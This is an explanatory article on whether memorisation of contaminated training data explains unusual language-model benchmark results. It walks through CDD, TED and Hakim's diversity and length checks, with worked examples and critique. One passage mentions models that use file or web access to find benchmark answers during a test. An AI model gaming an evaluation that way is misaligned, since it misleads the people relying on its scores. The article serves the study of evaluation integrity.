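# Testing whether memorisation explains unusual benchmark results: response diversity, length variation and other contamination checks

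## What are contamination and memorisation, and what odd results could they explain?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers that developers and outside evaluators use to score language models. Each question and its reference answer form an item, and the score is usually the share of items a model answers correctly. The score is useful only if the model works out its answers, so that success on these items predicts success on similar ones. But most benchmarks are public, and developers train models on large amounts of web text, which can include the questions and their answers.

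Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers, exact or reworded, in a model's training data. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a particular training text or answer. Contamination can cause memorisation but doesn't always, and neither can be detected from the score alone. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to two students who both get 92% in an exam, one by reasoning and the other by using the answer key. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI cited both contamination and faults in the test itself as reasons for dropping this leading test of software repair.

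### How a model produces and learns an answer

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it gives every token i in its vocabulary a score z_i. The token's probability is proportional to exp(z_i / t), where t is a setting called the temperature. Temperature sampling draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. A higher t makes the probabilities more even and the text more varied, while a lower t concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Greedy decoding, the limit as t approaches 0, always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs in principle give the same output.

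The probabilities come from training, which has several stages, and benchmark items can enter at any of them. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, either by adjusting all of the model's parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that determine its behaviour) or by training a small add-on and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Developers may also use reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model writes solutions, a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and the training makes rewarded solutions more probable.

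### One item and two contaminated models

GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, has an item in which Martha has 18 crayons, loses half of them and buys a set of 20. The reference solution halves 18, adds 20 and arrives at 29. In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) put ten copies each of this item and 99 others into the fine-tuning data of Pythia-410M, a small open model with about 400 million parameters. In one run, Sela trained only an add-on equal to 0.19% of the model's parameters, and the model answered 42 under greedy decoding and 38 in a random sample. In another run, Sela trained every parameter, and the model gave the reference solution word for word in both the greedy answer and the random sample.

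Both models were contaminated by the crayon item, but only the fully fine-tuned one memorised it. The other model could not recite the item after training on ten copies, but it had learned GSM8K's layout and way of annotating sums, and it assigned measurably higher probability to the contaminated questions than before.

Memorising an answer does not always raise a model's score. A model that can already halve 18 and add 20 gains nothing from having memorised the solution. A model may also memorise an answer it would otherwise get wrong and still not benefit. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, measured memorisation and its effect on task performance separately in BERT, an early language model, which they pretrained on Wikipedia mixed with labelled test sentences. In one setting, the model was 15 percentage points better at filling in labels for sentences it had seen in pretraining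 than for unseen ones. After fine-tuning on the task, its advantage on the seen sentences was under one point.

Whether a memorised answer raises a model's score can depend on the form of the question. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted test items at controlled rates into the pretraining text of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Some items came from WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and were inserted as multiple-choice questions. When the researchers posed these items as sentences with a blank to fill, accuracy fell as the number of training copies rose. Models trained on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, failed the questions in their original wording. All these models are small by the standards of 2026, and larger ones may carry a memorised answer over to a new format more readily. The experiments still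 show that contamination doesn't always lead to memorisation, nor memorisation to a higher score.

### Exact copies, variants and practice

Exact contamination means the training data contain a copy of the item as printed. Variant contamination means they contain no exact copy but do contain a reworded or restructured version, such as a problem in which Tom has 18 marbles, gives half away and gets 20 more. Practice on the same kind of task means they contain thousands of other word problems but no version of Martha's.

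Researchers disagree about whether training on practice problems counts as contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) uses a similar three-way division and calls all three categories contamination, labelling the last "domain-level". *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) limits the term to exposure that leaks some information about the correct answer to a test item, and calls skill acquired from other examples "prior task understanding". The narrower definition suits a study of recitation, because a model cannot recite an answer that was never in its training data. For borderline cases, Angulo and colleagues suggest asking whether keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure. Secrecy would have kept out a translated or half-paraphrased item, which therefore counts as direct contamination, but not practice problems.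 They also describe models that use access to files or the web to find the answers during the test. Checks for memorisation don't apply to that case, because the answers don't come from training.

Training on similar problems can have much the same effect as contamination. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) imagine one model trained on three GSM8K-style problems and another trained on 10,000. The first may still have to reason through the next problem, while the second may only need to apply a familiar pattern. Palavalli and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large (2019) extra training on either the test items or fresh items of the same kind, and the fresh items often helped as much as the test items.

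Variants of test items appear to be common in training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the publicly available training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are texts that differ from a test item in wording but share its logical core, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from the site CodeForces. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Their definition is broad, since it also includes training texts that pose a broader problem than the test item does. The 100% figure for MBPP also partly reflects how ordinary its exercises are. One is to flatten a nested list, which almost any large collection of code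 will do somewhere. Even so, a developer's assurance that exact copies were removed leaves most of the question of contamination open.

The same researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, and accuracy rose as much on the other half as on the duplicated half. Recitation cannot explain the gain on the other half, because those answers were not in the fine-tuning data. Contamination may therefore inflate a model's score even when only part of the increase, or none of it, comes from memorised answers.

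### Odd results and what memorisation would have to look like

A model sometimes scores far above others of similar size and training effort. Memorisation can explain this only if the high scorer memorised more answers to items it would otherwise get wrong than the other models did. If all the models gain equally from contamination, the gap remains unexplained. Evidence that the high scorer was exposed to the items is not enough either, because, as *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) points out, newer models tend to be both more capable and more exposed. The paper's remedy is to compare each model with itself. Memorising an item should help a model more on the original wording than on a paraphrase, while skill should help equally on both.

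For memorisation to explain a gap between one model's results on old and new questions, the model must have memorised much of the older set and nothing of a set that appeared after its developers had collected their training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics. Given the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a selection of competition problems, the model supplied the rest exactly for 54.6% of them. It also answered 53.6% of the truncated questions correctly. Llama3.1-8B, a general model of similar size, completed 3.8% of the questions. On a later version of another benchmark, LiveMathBench, neither model completed any.

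A drop in accuracy on newer questions is weak evidence of memorisation, because the newer questions may be harder. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that the drop depends heavily on how the questions were written, even when the source material is the same. Questions that a language model wrote from papers known to be in the training data showed no drop, so the absence of a drop does not rule out contamination.

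Contamination could explain a sudden jump in scores between two versions of a model in more than one way. The newer version's training data may include the benchmark, or more copies of it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, pretrained small models on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, the benchmark from which MATH-500 comes. Scores barely changed with up to about ten copies but rose sharply at around 100, so a steady increase in copies can look like a sudden gain in ability. Alternatively, the older version may have already memorised the answers, and further training only made them easier to bring out.

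Wu and colleagues favour this last explanation for a puzzling result in reinforcement learning. Training with random rewards, which carry no information about which solutions are right, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 but did little or nothing for Llama. When they repeated the training on freshly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards gave Qwen no reliable gain. The evaluation had also put each MATH-500 question in a chat format that Qwen handled badly before the training. This made its starting score too low, and much of the apparent improvement came from adapting to the format.

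Results in which smaller models beat larger ones are the hardest to explain by memorisation. The small models must have memorised answers that the large ones have not, but larger models normally memorise more. At equal numbers of copies, Wei and colleagues found stronger memorisation in their 8-billion-parameter models than in those with 1 billion, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models gained more. The small models would therefore need different training data, such as more copies of the items, or the same number in a smaller body of text, where Wei and colleagues found that each copy increases memorisation more. Models also retain copies seen late in training better than early ones.

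Alternatively, the large models may be the contaminated ones. In the *Hubble* experiments, models did worse on WinoGrande items that were nearly identical to ones in their training data than on items with no such match. A large model that has memorised the answer to a slightly different question could lose marks in the same way, while a small model that has memorised nothing would be unaffected.

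The hypothesis is even harder to sustain when many models are involved. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) compared 31 models, found that small ones did better on 115 of 1,485 items, and considered contamination as a rival explanation. For contamination to explain this result, small models from several developers would all have to have memorised many of the same answers, while larger models from the same developers had not.

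### What an outside tester can get hold of

Which of these explanations a tester can check depends on their access to the model. With only text outputs, the minimum, a tester can ask a question many times and compare the wording and length of the answers, cut a question short and see whether the model completes it, or reword it and see whether accuracy falls. None of these tests can prove that a model is uncontaminated. Angulo and colleagues hold that, for models whose weights are secret, the truthful entry for contamination is often "unknown".

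Some services also return token probabilities. A tester can use these to compute the perplexity of a benchmark question, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, and check whether it is lower than for comparable text. With downloadable weights, the tester can obtain probabilities for any text, fully control decoding, and train the model further, as Sela and Wu and colleagues did.

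Researchers can search training data directly for test questions, but few developers release the data. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, looked at the ten highest-ranked models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that no developer had disclosed what its model was trained on. When the data are open, a search can be conclusive. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. Olmo 3's developers had reported scores on ZebraLogic and have since corrected the error.

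Researchers often measure a detection method by its AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random contaminated item above a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Calculating AUC requires knowing which items are contaminated, so the clearest figures come from experiments in which researchers contaminate a model on purpose. In Sela's run with the small add-on, which left the crayon problem unsolved, perplexity had an AUC of 0.86. A test that looks only for nearly identical sampled answers had an AUC of 0.50.

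## Why would a memorised answer come out nearly the same every time?

CDD (Contamination Detection via output Distribution) is the test that did no better than guessing on Sela's crayon model. *Generalization or Memorization* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to detect contamination from a model's text outputs alone. CDD is the starting point for testing memorisation through response diversity.

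The probability that a model produces a particular text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Training on a text raises these probabilities. If they all come close to 1, the product stays high even over many tokens, and random sampling will keep returning the same text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that they would produce the next 50 exactly as printed. For a passage of *The Great Gatsby*, this probability was 35% for Llama 1 30B, so about one sample in three would reproduce the passage. If each token had a probability of 90%, the probability of all 50 would be only 0.5%.

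Researchers had already used repetition as a sign of memorisation in image generators. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) generated 500 images for each caption, each from different random noise, and predicted memorisation if at least ten were nearly identical. Many images looked alike for trivial reasons, such as a grey background, so the paper compared them tile by tile. Repetition is evidence of memorisation only if outputs the model had not memorised would have differed.

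### The steps of CDD

CDD tests one model on one item at a time. The tester has the model answer once with greedy decoding and 50 times by sampling at temperature 0.8, then compares the samples with the greedy response. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) points out that greedy decoding can miss the most probable text overall, because it picks the most probable token one step at a time. But a strongly memorised text has a very probable token at every step, so greedy decoding will normally find it.

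The tester then measures each sample's edit distance from the greedy response, which is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or substitute to turn one text into the other. Peakedness is the share of samples that are close to the greedy response:

Peakedness = (number of samples with edit distance ≤ α × l) / n

Here n is the number of samples, l is the length of the longest sample in tokens, capped at 100, and α is 0.05. When l reaches the cap, a sample counts as a near-copy if it is at most five edits away. CDD flags the item as contaminated if peakedness exceeds 0.01. With 50 samples, each near-copy adds 0.02, so one is enough to flag the item.

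Dong and colleagues considered measuring the distance to the benchmark's reference answer, but chose the model's greedy response so that CDD could also detect variant contamination, where the model may have memorised a different solution from the published one. Peakedness therefore does not depend on whether the answers are correct. A model that makes the same mistake 50 times gets the same value as one that recites the reference answer 50 times.

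### A worked example

HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short Python problems with unit tests. Problem 122 asks for a function that looks at the first k numbers in a list and adds up those with at most two digits. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B, an open coding model, so that it saw the reference solution twice, and then printed ten of its responses. For illustration, take this one as the greedy response:

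`return sum(x for x in arr[:k] if len(str(x)) <= 2)`

It has 23 tokens if every name, number and symbol counts as one. The other nine responses differ from it as follows:

| Difference from the greedy response | Responses | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Adds a pair of square brackets | 2 | 2 |
| Calls the variable a or e instead of x | 2 | 3 |
| Calls the variable e and adds brackets | 1 | 5 |
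| Adds a comment line | 1 | 8 |
| Leaves out the digit check | 1 | 14 |
| Puts the condition in the wrong place | 1 | 15 |

The longest response, the one with the comment, has 31 tokens. The limit is therefore 0.05 × 31 = 1.55 edits, and only the exact copy counts as a near-copy. Peakedness is 1/9, or 0.11. If there had been a tenth sample of 100 tokens, the limit would have risen to five edits for every sample, six of the ten would have counted as near-copies, and peakedness would have been 0.6. CDD flags the item either way, but one long response can change peakedness a lot.

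None of the ten responses matches the reference solution exactly, because that solution names its variable "elem". The model had learned the solution's form without reproducing it word for word. When Dong and colleagues trained CodeLlama on a rewritten solution that used a loop, five of the ten printed responses were exact copies of the rewrite. Without either kind of training, the model wrote ten different programs, nearly all of them wrong. Some of that variety came from the model's inability to solve the problem.

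### The chance of an accidental repeat

Dong and colleagues originally justified CDD with a calculation. If an uncontaminated model gives each token of a 100-token text a probability of 0.95, the chance that a sample reproduces the text is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. They concluded that a model that keeps giving identical or very similar outputs has most likely memorised them.

The answer changes drastically with the probability per token:

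| Probability per token | Chance that one sample repeats a given 100-token text | Chance that at least one of 50 samples does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.00003 | 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | almost 1 |

At 0.99 per token, more than a third of samples would repeat the text exactly without any memorisation. The argument therefore depends on how confident an uncontaminated model is, and the figure of 0.95 was an assumption. Even at 0.95, about a quarter of clean items would produce at least one exact repeat of the greedy response in 50 samples (last column), and one repeat is enough for CDD to flag an item at its default threshold. Shorter answers are more likely to repeat. HumanEval's reference solutions average 69 tokens by Sela's count, and at 0.95 per token the chance of repeating a text of that length is 0.03.

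CDD also samples at temperature 0.8, which makes likely tokens even more likely. A token with a probability of 0.95 at temperature 1 has a probability of at least 0.975 at 0.8, and the chance of repeating 100 such tokens is at least 0.08. CDD also counts near-copies, while the calculation covers only exact ones. At 0.95 per token, a 100-token sample picks a different token from the greedy response five times on average. If each change replaced one token and the text then continued as before, about 62% of samples would fall within five edits. A different token often changes everything after it, so the true share should be lower, but it could still be far above 0.6%.

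A single average probability also describes how models write poorly. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined more than a million tokens of the model Qwen3-8B's reasoning on competition mathematics. For half of the tokens, the model was almost certain what came next. For a fifth, it was at least about as uncertain as a coin toss, often at words such as "however" or "suppose" that set the direction of the argument. The chance of a repeat therefore depends mainly on the number of real choices. A 100-token answer with three even two-way choices and no other uncertainty recurs one time in eight. With ten such choices, its average token probability is still 0.95, but it recurs only about one time in a thousand.

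How much an answer can vary depends on the task. Cooper and colleagues found that when a model assigned a high probability to a long passage of a training text, it had almost always memorised the passage. But they studied books, where the preceding 50 tokens seldom determine the next 50. A benchmark question is written to determine its answer, and a simple one may also allow little variation in the working. A confident model can therefore give nearly the same answer every time to a question it has never seen, and be wrongly flagged as having memorised it.

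Measurements on CodeLlama gave mixed support to the assumption of 0.95. In one of Dong and colleagues' experiments, exact matches made up 0.35% of comparisons before the model was trained on the items, and more than 20 times that share after one exposure. In an extended version of the paper, however, Dong and colleagues reported that the ordinary CodeLlama-7B repeated its greedy response exactly in 4.2% of samples on average, and in more than a fifth of samples on 7.3% of HumanEval items. Either the model had already been trained on some of those items, or clean models repeat themselves more often than the calculation assumes.

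### Tests on deliberately contaminated models

To validate CDD, Dong and colleagues built DETCON, a set of 2,224 detection tasks. In each task, a detector has to decide whether a particular model had trained on a particular item. The researchers fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B and CodeGen-6.7B on HumanEval, and Llama2-7B and Bloom-7B on GSM8K. They varied the learning rate, the amount of other training data and the number of exposures, from 1 to 20, and used both original and rewritten solutions. These are the 2024 results:

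| Benchmark | CDD accuracy | CDD F1 score | CDD AUC | Perplexity AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.715 | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.491 |
| GSM8K | 0.706 | 0.765 | 0.846 | 0.699 |

The F1 score combines the share of contaminated tasks that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, so it can be used with accuracy to estimate the false alarms. Assuming that each benchmark had equal numbers of contaminated and clean tasks, CDD's scores imply that it found about 65% of the contaminated HumanEval tasks and wrongly flagged about 22% of the clean ones. On GSM8K it found about 96% but wrongly flagged more than half of the clean tasks. This many false alarms would be expected when a single near-copy is enough to cross the threshold. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and its value of 0.85 on GSM8K suggests that a stricter setting would have worked better. Dong and colleagues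 chose the settings by intuition and acknowledged that they could be improved.

CDD outperformed perplexity partly because of the rewritten solutions. The researchers computed perplexity on the original answer, which a model trained only on a rewrite had never seen. CDD doesn't require a specific answer to check against, and it was the only method they tried that continued to work well on variant contamination. It also remained effective, with an AUC of 0.749, when they trained models on three different versions of each leaked item.

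A more serious difficulty is that DETCON's clean responses came from the same four models before any fine-tuning. If fine-tuning makes answers more uniform in general, that effect counts as successful detection. A fairer control would have been models fine-tuned for just as long on other problems of the same kind.

Dong and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested mainly code and reasoning problems, and that CDD needs many samples per item. They also noted that they had fine-tuned small add-ons rather than whole models, and had assumed that the four original models were clean. CDD performed less well in later tests under other conditions. Sela's small models often showed no peakedness after contamination. In *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks*, Mathis (2025) found that CDD could not reliably separate mathematics problems in a model's pretraining data from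 new ones of matched difficulty.

### ChatGPT on old, rewritten and new problems

Dong and colleagues also applied CDD to two 2023 versions (0613 and 1106) of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT. They had no access to the training data, so they compared HumanEval with a rewritten version of it and with 90 of the easiest problems that the programming site Codeforces had published since May 2023. They also made CDD stricter by counting only exact copies of the greedy response and flagging an item only if its peakedness exceeded 0.2.

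| Problems | Version | Responses that passed the tests | Average peakedness | Items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0613 | 61.3% | 0.131 | 23.8% |
| HumanEval | 1106 | 72.5% | 0.233 | 41.5% |
| Rewritten HumanEval | 0613 | 43.0% | 0.046 | 9.8% |
| Rewritten HumanEval | 1106 | 46.8% | 0.059 | 11.0% |
| New Codeforces problems | 0613 | 6.2% | 0.005 | 0% |
| New Codeforces problems | 1106 | 7.9% | 0.006 | 0% |

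They concluded that ChatGPT was probably contaminated with HumanEval and that the contamination had grown as the model learned from new data. The dates do not support the second conclusion. Microsoft's *gpt-35-turbo-16k* page lists a training data cutoff of September 2021 for both versions, and OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page lists the same cutoff for the model. The later version may have been fine-tuned differently, which could have exposed it to HumanEval problems or simply made its code more uniform.

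Difficulty, rather than memorisation, could explain the contrast with Codeforces, because GPT-3.5 solved few of those problems and models tend to give more varied answers to problems they find hard. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for five programs for each of 829 problems. For 76% of the problems in CodeContests, a set of competition problems, there was no test on which all five programs gave the same output, compared with 48% for HumanEval. They also found that setting the temperature to 0 did not guarantee the same code each time, so CDD's greedy response isn't a fixed reference when the model is an online service.

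The pattern also appears in mathematics. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) reports an experiment with 40 solutions to each of 7,500 problems from the MATH training set. Every model tested gave more distinct final answers as difficulty rose, and the number was also higher where the models were wrong. So the Codeforces result would be unsurprising even if GPT-3.5 had never seen HumanEval.

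The rewritten HumanEval is a better comparison because it keeps the underlying tasks, and Dong and colleagues cited it as evidence against difficulty as the explanation. But the rewriting also replaced the function signatures, translated the instructions into German, French and Chinese, and used different example tests. These changes could have made the problems harder, and the pass rate did fall, by 30% for version 0613 and 35% for version 1106. Peakedness fell proportionally more, by 65% and 74%. That fits memorisation, but nobody had measured how much peakedness falls when clean items become harder. Rewriting some unseen problems of similar difficulty in the same way would have measured this.

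Comparing models on the same problems is more informative. From version 0613 to 1106, average peakedness rose by 77% on HumanEval but only by about 30% on each of the other two sets. A general shift towards uniform answers could explain the increase common to all three sets, but the additional rise on HumanEval needs another explanation. The extended paper's figures for other models also suggest that 1106 is unusual. CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat and the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B passed HumanEval's tests slightly more often than version 0613, and their average peakedness was 0.110 and 0.089. Version 0613 was not far above these at 0.131, but 1106 was much higher at 0.233.

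Even so, a high value alone does not show what caused it. The chat and instruction-tuned models had higher peakedness than their base models. For CodeQwen, it rose from 0.036 to 0.110. Dong and colleagues took this as a sign that instruction tuning introduces variant contamination, but training a model to answer in a consistent style could have the same effect.

### Removing the near-copies before scoring

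Dong and colleagues proposed a companion method, TED (Trustworthy Evaluation via output Distribution), to estimate what a contaminated model would have scored without contamination. TED discards every sample within two edits of the greedy response, keeps only one of any identical samples that remain, and scores the rest. The researchers tested the two rules separately and together on models with increasing exposure to the benchmark. The table shows the share of responses that were correct:

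| Exposures to each item | 0 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.219 | 0.257 | 0.553 | 0.846 | 0.930 |
| Removing duplicates only | 0.212 | 0.244 | 0.486 | 0.740 | 0.831 |
| Removing near-copies of the greedy response only | 0.212 | 0.242 | 0.371 | 0.335 | 0.320 |
| Both rules (TED) | 0.209 | 0.241 | 0.364 | 0.321 | 0.308 |

Nearly all of the correction came from removing near-copies of the greedy response. After 20 exposures, TED cut the score by about two thirds, from 0.930 to 0.308, though this was still well above the clean model's 0.219. It had little effect after one exposure, when there was little inflation to remove, and it lowered the clean model's score by only 0.01. The corrected score was furthest from the clean model's after seven exposures, when the model had learned the answers but still varied their wording enough that TED left many correct samples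 in place.

On HumanEval, TED reduced GPT-3.5's pass rate from 61.3% to 55.4% for version 0613 and from 72.5% to 59.6% for version 1106, which cut the newer version's lead from 11.2 points to 4.2. TED removes correct answers for being repetitive, whatever caused the repetition. A model that worked out the same correct program 50 times would have no responses left to score. The smaller lead is therefore not independent evidence that memorisation had produced the original one. The clean model in the table lost little because it rarely repeated itself.

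## How were response diversity and length used to defend a surprising result?

CDD checks one model's repeated answers for signs of memorisation. Hakim (2026) used a similar idea to argue that memorisation was an unlikely explanation for small models beating large ones on 115 of 1,485 items, because the responses varied widely in wording and length. But each model answered each item only once, so Hakim was comparing answers from different models.

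### Where the small models did better

Hakim took the items from five benchmarks: GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), and the multiple-choice benchmarks ARC-Easy (school science), CommonsenseQA and MMLU-STEM (the science and mathematics part of MMLU). The 31 models had between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and most dated from 2024. They all received the same short prompts and answered with greedy decoding, in at most 512 tokens. A program searched each response for an answer and marked the response wrong if it found none.

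Hakim called an item "inverse" if the small models' average accuracy on it was more than 5 points above the large models'. These items made up 7.7% of all items, and the small models scored 28.4 points higher on them on average. Large models did better on 48.1% of all items.

Hakim attributed the result to large models writing longer answers than a simple problem needs and making mistakes along the way. To test this, Hakim gave the 115 items to seven of the models with new instructions. The brief version asked for fewer than 50 words on GSM8K, ten words or fewer on BoolQ, and a letter plus one sentence on the multiple-choice items. The four large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while their median response shrank from 197 tokens to 78. The three small models' accuracy changed little, so their lead fell from 44.2 points to 14.8. On GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, the large models moved ahead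 by 7.7 to 15.9 points.

The paper is inconsistent about which models count as large. Hakim defines small as up to 10 billion parameters and large as at least 70 billion, and reports 10 small and 11 large models. But the paper's list contains 19 models in the small range and only four in the large one. Two of the four "large" models in the brevity experiment have 32 and 67 billion parameters, below Hakim's limit. This affects the memorisation hypothesis, which depends on identifying which models memorised the answers.

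### The three checks

Hakim's first check was for response diversity. For each item, it uses the share of responses that differ from one another:

Uniqueness = number of distinct responses / number of responses

Hakim reasoned that models reciting training data would converge on the same text. The second check was for variation in length, measured by the coefficient of variation:

CV = standard deviation of response lengths / mean response length

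Hakim took a coefficient of variation below 0.15 as a sign of memorisation and one above 0.30 as natural variation. For the third check, Hakim read 100 randomly chosen failures by large models. Hakim classified long, incorrect arguments as "over-reasoning" and suspiciously short responses as "memorisation avoidance", because they might indicate that the model had recognised the question. Hakim left the rest unclassified.

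| Benchmark | Inverse items | Unique responses | Length CV | Failures classed as over-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 13 | 100% | 1.21 | 76% |
| BoolQ | 34 | 94.7% | 0.45 | 82% |
| ARC-Easy | 28 or 29 | 100% | 0.83 | 43% |
| CommonsenseQA | 28 or 29 | 100% | 0.92 | 41% |
| MMLU-STEM | 11 | 89.3% | 0.31 | 52% |

On BoolQ, 3.7% of responses followed a common template and 1.6% were exact repeats. On MMLU-STEM, the figures were 7.5% and 3.2%. Hakim thought these similar responses probably came from models reasoning in the same way about easy questions.

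Finally, Hakim used Fisher's exact test to check whether the signs of contamination were associated with inverse items. The result was p = 0.23, meaning that if the two were unrelated, an association at least this strong would occur 23% of the time. The effect size (φ) was 0.12, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Hakim took this as support for a real difference in capability.

### Five models that recite their answers

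Suppose five models have each memorised a different solution to the same question and reproduce it whenever they are given that question. The solutions are 40, 80, 120, 200 and 360 tokens long. All five responses are distinct, so uniqueness is 100%. The mean length is 160 tokens and the standard deviation is 113, which gives a CV of 0.71. Both results would pass Hakim's checks comfortably, although every answer is memorised.

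Sampling each model 50 times would reveal the recitation, because the 250 responses would contain only five different texts and the length CV within each model would be 0.

The length check can also produce false positives. If five models work out an answer for themselves in 150, 155, 160, 165 and 170 tokens, the CV is 0.04, and Hakim's cut-off would indicate memorisation.

The reason is that variation in length has two parts. For repeated responses to one item by several models:

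Total variance = average variance within each model + variance between the models' mean lengths

Memorisation should affect how much a single model's responses to the same item vary. Hakim had only one greedy response per model for each item, so any variation on an item could only come from differences between models. Some models are wordier than others whether or not they have memorised anything.

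The uniqueness check has the same problem. Fu and colleagues, who surveyed the assumptions behind contamination tests, define this check's assumption in terms of repeated samples from a single model, so it doesn't imply anything about how similar two models' answers should be. Developers train on different data, which may include different solutions to the same item. A model may also have memorised only the final answer and generate its own explanation.

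The check counts against one form of the memorisation hypothesis. The simplest way for small models from several developers to share an advantage would be if they had all memorised the printed solutions that come with GSM8K. If they recited those solutions exactly, their responses would be identical, and uniqueness on GSM8K would fall below 100%. Hakim's result makes such recitation unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because one extra word at the end makes two recitations distinct.

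Clean models should also show high uniqueness on longer answers, because two different models should match even less often than two samples from one model. High uniqueness is therefore almost certain under both explanations and can't help to choose between them.

On BoolQ, uniqueness depends largely on whether the models followed instructions. The prompt asked them to answer with only "Yes" or "No". If all 31 models had done so, each item would have had at most two distinct responses, and uniqueness would have been no higher than about 6%, with or without memorisation. The reported 94.7% means that most models wrote something longer, and BoolQ responses did average more than 100 tokens.

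### The cut-offs for length

Hakim's appendix on the checks cites no source for the cut-offs of 0.15 and 0.30. It also describes no test on a model known to be contaminated, which would have shown whether memorisation produces a CV below 0.15. Fine-tuning one of the small models on some of the items, as Sela and Dong and colleagues did, would have been an easy way to make one. Without that test, a CV above 0.15 can't be read as evidence against memorisation.

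The paper also wrongly reports that three datasets are above 0.30 and that the other two approach it. All five values are above 0.30, including MMLU-STEM's 0.31. Three would be the correct count for any cut-off between 0.45 and 0.83. The mistake understates Hakim's case but leaves some doubt about which cut-off Hakim used.

Hakim gives one CV for each dataset. If it comes from pooling responses to different items, it also includes differences in solution length between items. GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps. If length is proportional to the number of steps and each number of steps is equally common, the printed solutions have a mean of five steps and a standard deviation of two. A model that had memorised the entire benchmark and recited every solution perfectly would therefore have a CV of 0.40 and pass the check.

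GSM8K's reported CV of 1.21 is high enough to need explaining. With responses capped at 512 tokens, a CV of this size requires a mean below about 208 tokens and very uneven lengths. For example, 80% of responses at 60 tokens and 20% at the cap would give a CV of 1.20. At least five of the 31 models were base models, which have had no training in answering questions and often carry on writing after they have solved a problem. The CV may therefore reflect when the models stopped more than how they found their answers. A base model could raise the CV by reciting a memorised solution and then continuing with an invented problem until it reached the cap.

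Differences between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, may add a little more variation. In the brevity experiment, Hakim measured each response with the model's own tokenizer, so the same text from two models could have different lengths. Counting characters would avoid this.

### Why classify only the large models' failures?

The most obvious memorisation hypothesis is that small models succeeded on the inverse items because they had memorised the answers. Testing this would mean examining the small models' correct responses, but Hakim examined the large models' incorrect ones. A long, mistaken argument from a 405-billion-parameter model is not evidence of how a 2-billion-parameter model got the answer right.

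The classification is more relevant to the possibility that the large models were the contaminated ones and lost marks by recalling the answer to a similar question. Such a model might give a short, confident, wrong answer. Hakim found mostly long answers, which is some evidence against this explanation. But 12% to 24% of failures, depending on the dataset, fell into the category that Hakim defined as suggesting recognition of the question. On ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA, over-reasoning accounted for less than half of the failures, and at least a third fitted neither category.

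These percentages are also imprecise. If Hakim divided the 100 failures evenly among the five datasets, each is based on about 20 responses and has a standard error of around 10 points. The appendix doesn't mention a second reader or any attempt to hide which model wrote each response. This matters because categorising the responses requires judgement, and Hakim already had a hypothesis about overthinking.

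*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) used a more careful procedure to compare 19 models that process both images and text. The researchers collected questions that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one from the same family got wrong. GPT-5.4 classified 1,300 of these cases without being told which model was which, and three of the researchers independently labelled 127, with fairly good agreement. By majority vote, they attributed 84.3% of the cases to real errors by the larger model and the rest to faulty or ambiguous questions, whereas GPT-5.4's figure for real errors was 97.4%. This gap shows how much the result can depend on who classifies the cases. Saxena and colleagues also said they could not rule out contamination that varied with model size.

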